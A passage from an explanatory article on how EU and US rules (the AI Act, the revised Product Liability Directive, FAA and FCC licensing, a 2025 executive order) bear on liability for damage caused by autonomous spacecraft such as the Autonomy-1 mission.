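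The EU's general rules on AI do not settle who is liable for damage caused by autonomous spacecraft. Bratu and Freeland found that the European Commission's proposals of 2021 and 2022 contained almost nothing about AI in space. The EU has since adopted the AI Act and a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. The Commission has dropped its separate proposal on AI liability. The directive could affect a homeowner's claim against a manufacturer, but it does not change what one state owes another.

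In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches and re-entries and requires up to $500 million of insurance against third-party claims. The FCC licenses satellites' use of radio and asks operators how they will limit debris and collisions. SpaceX sends its half-yearly manoeuvre reports to the FCC, so a regulator already has some of the evidence a claimant would need. Neither agency's licence was designed to cover everything an autonomous spacecraft might do in orbit. In August 2025, the president ordered the Department of Commerce to propose a way of authorising new kinds of mission that existing rules do not clearly cover. The order places no duty on operators, but a mission like Autonomy-1 could be an early test of whatever rules follow.
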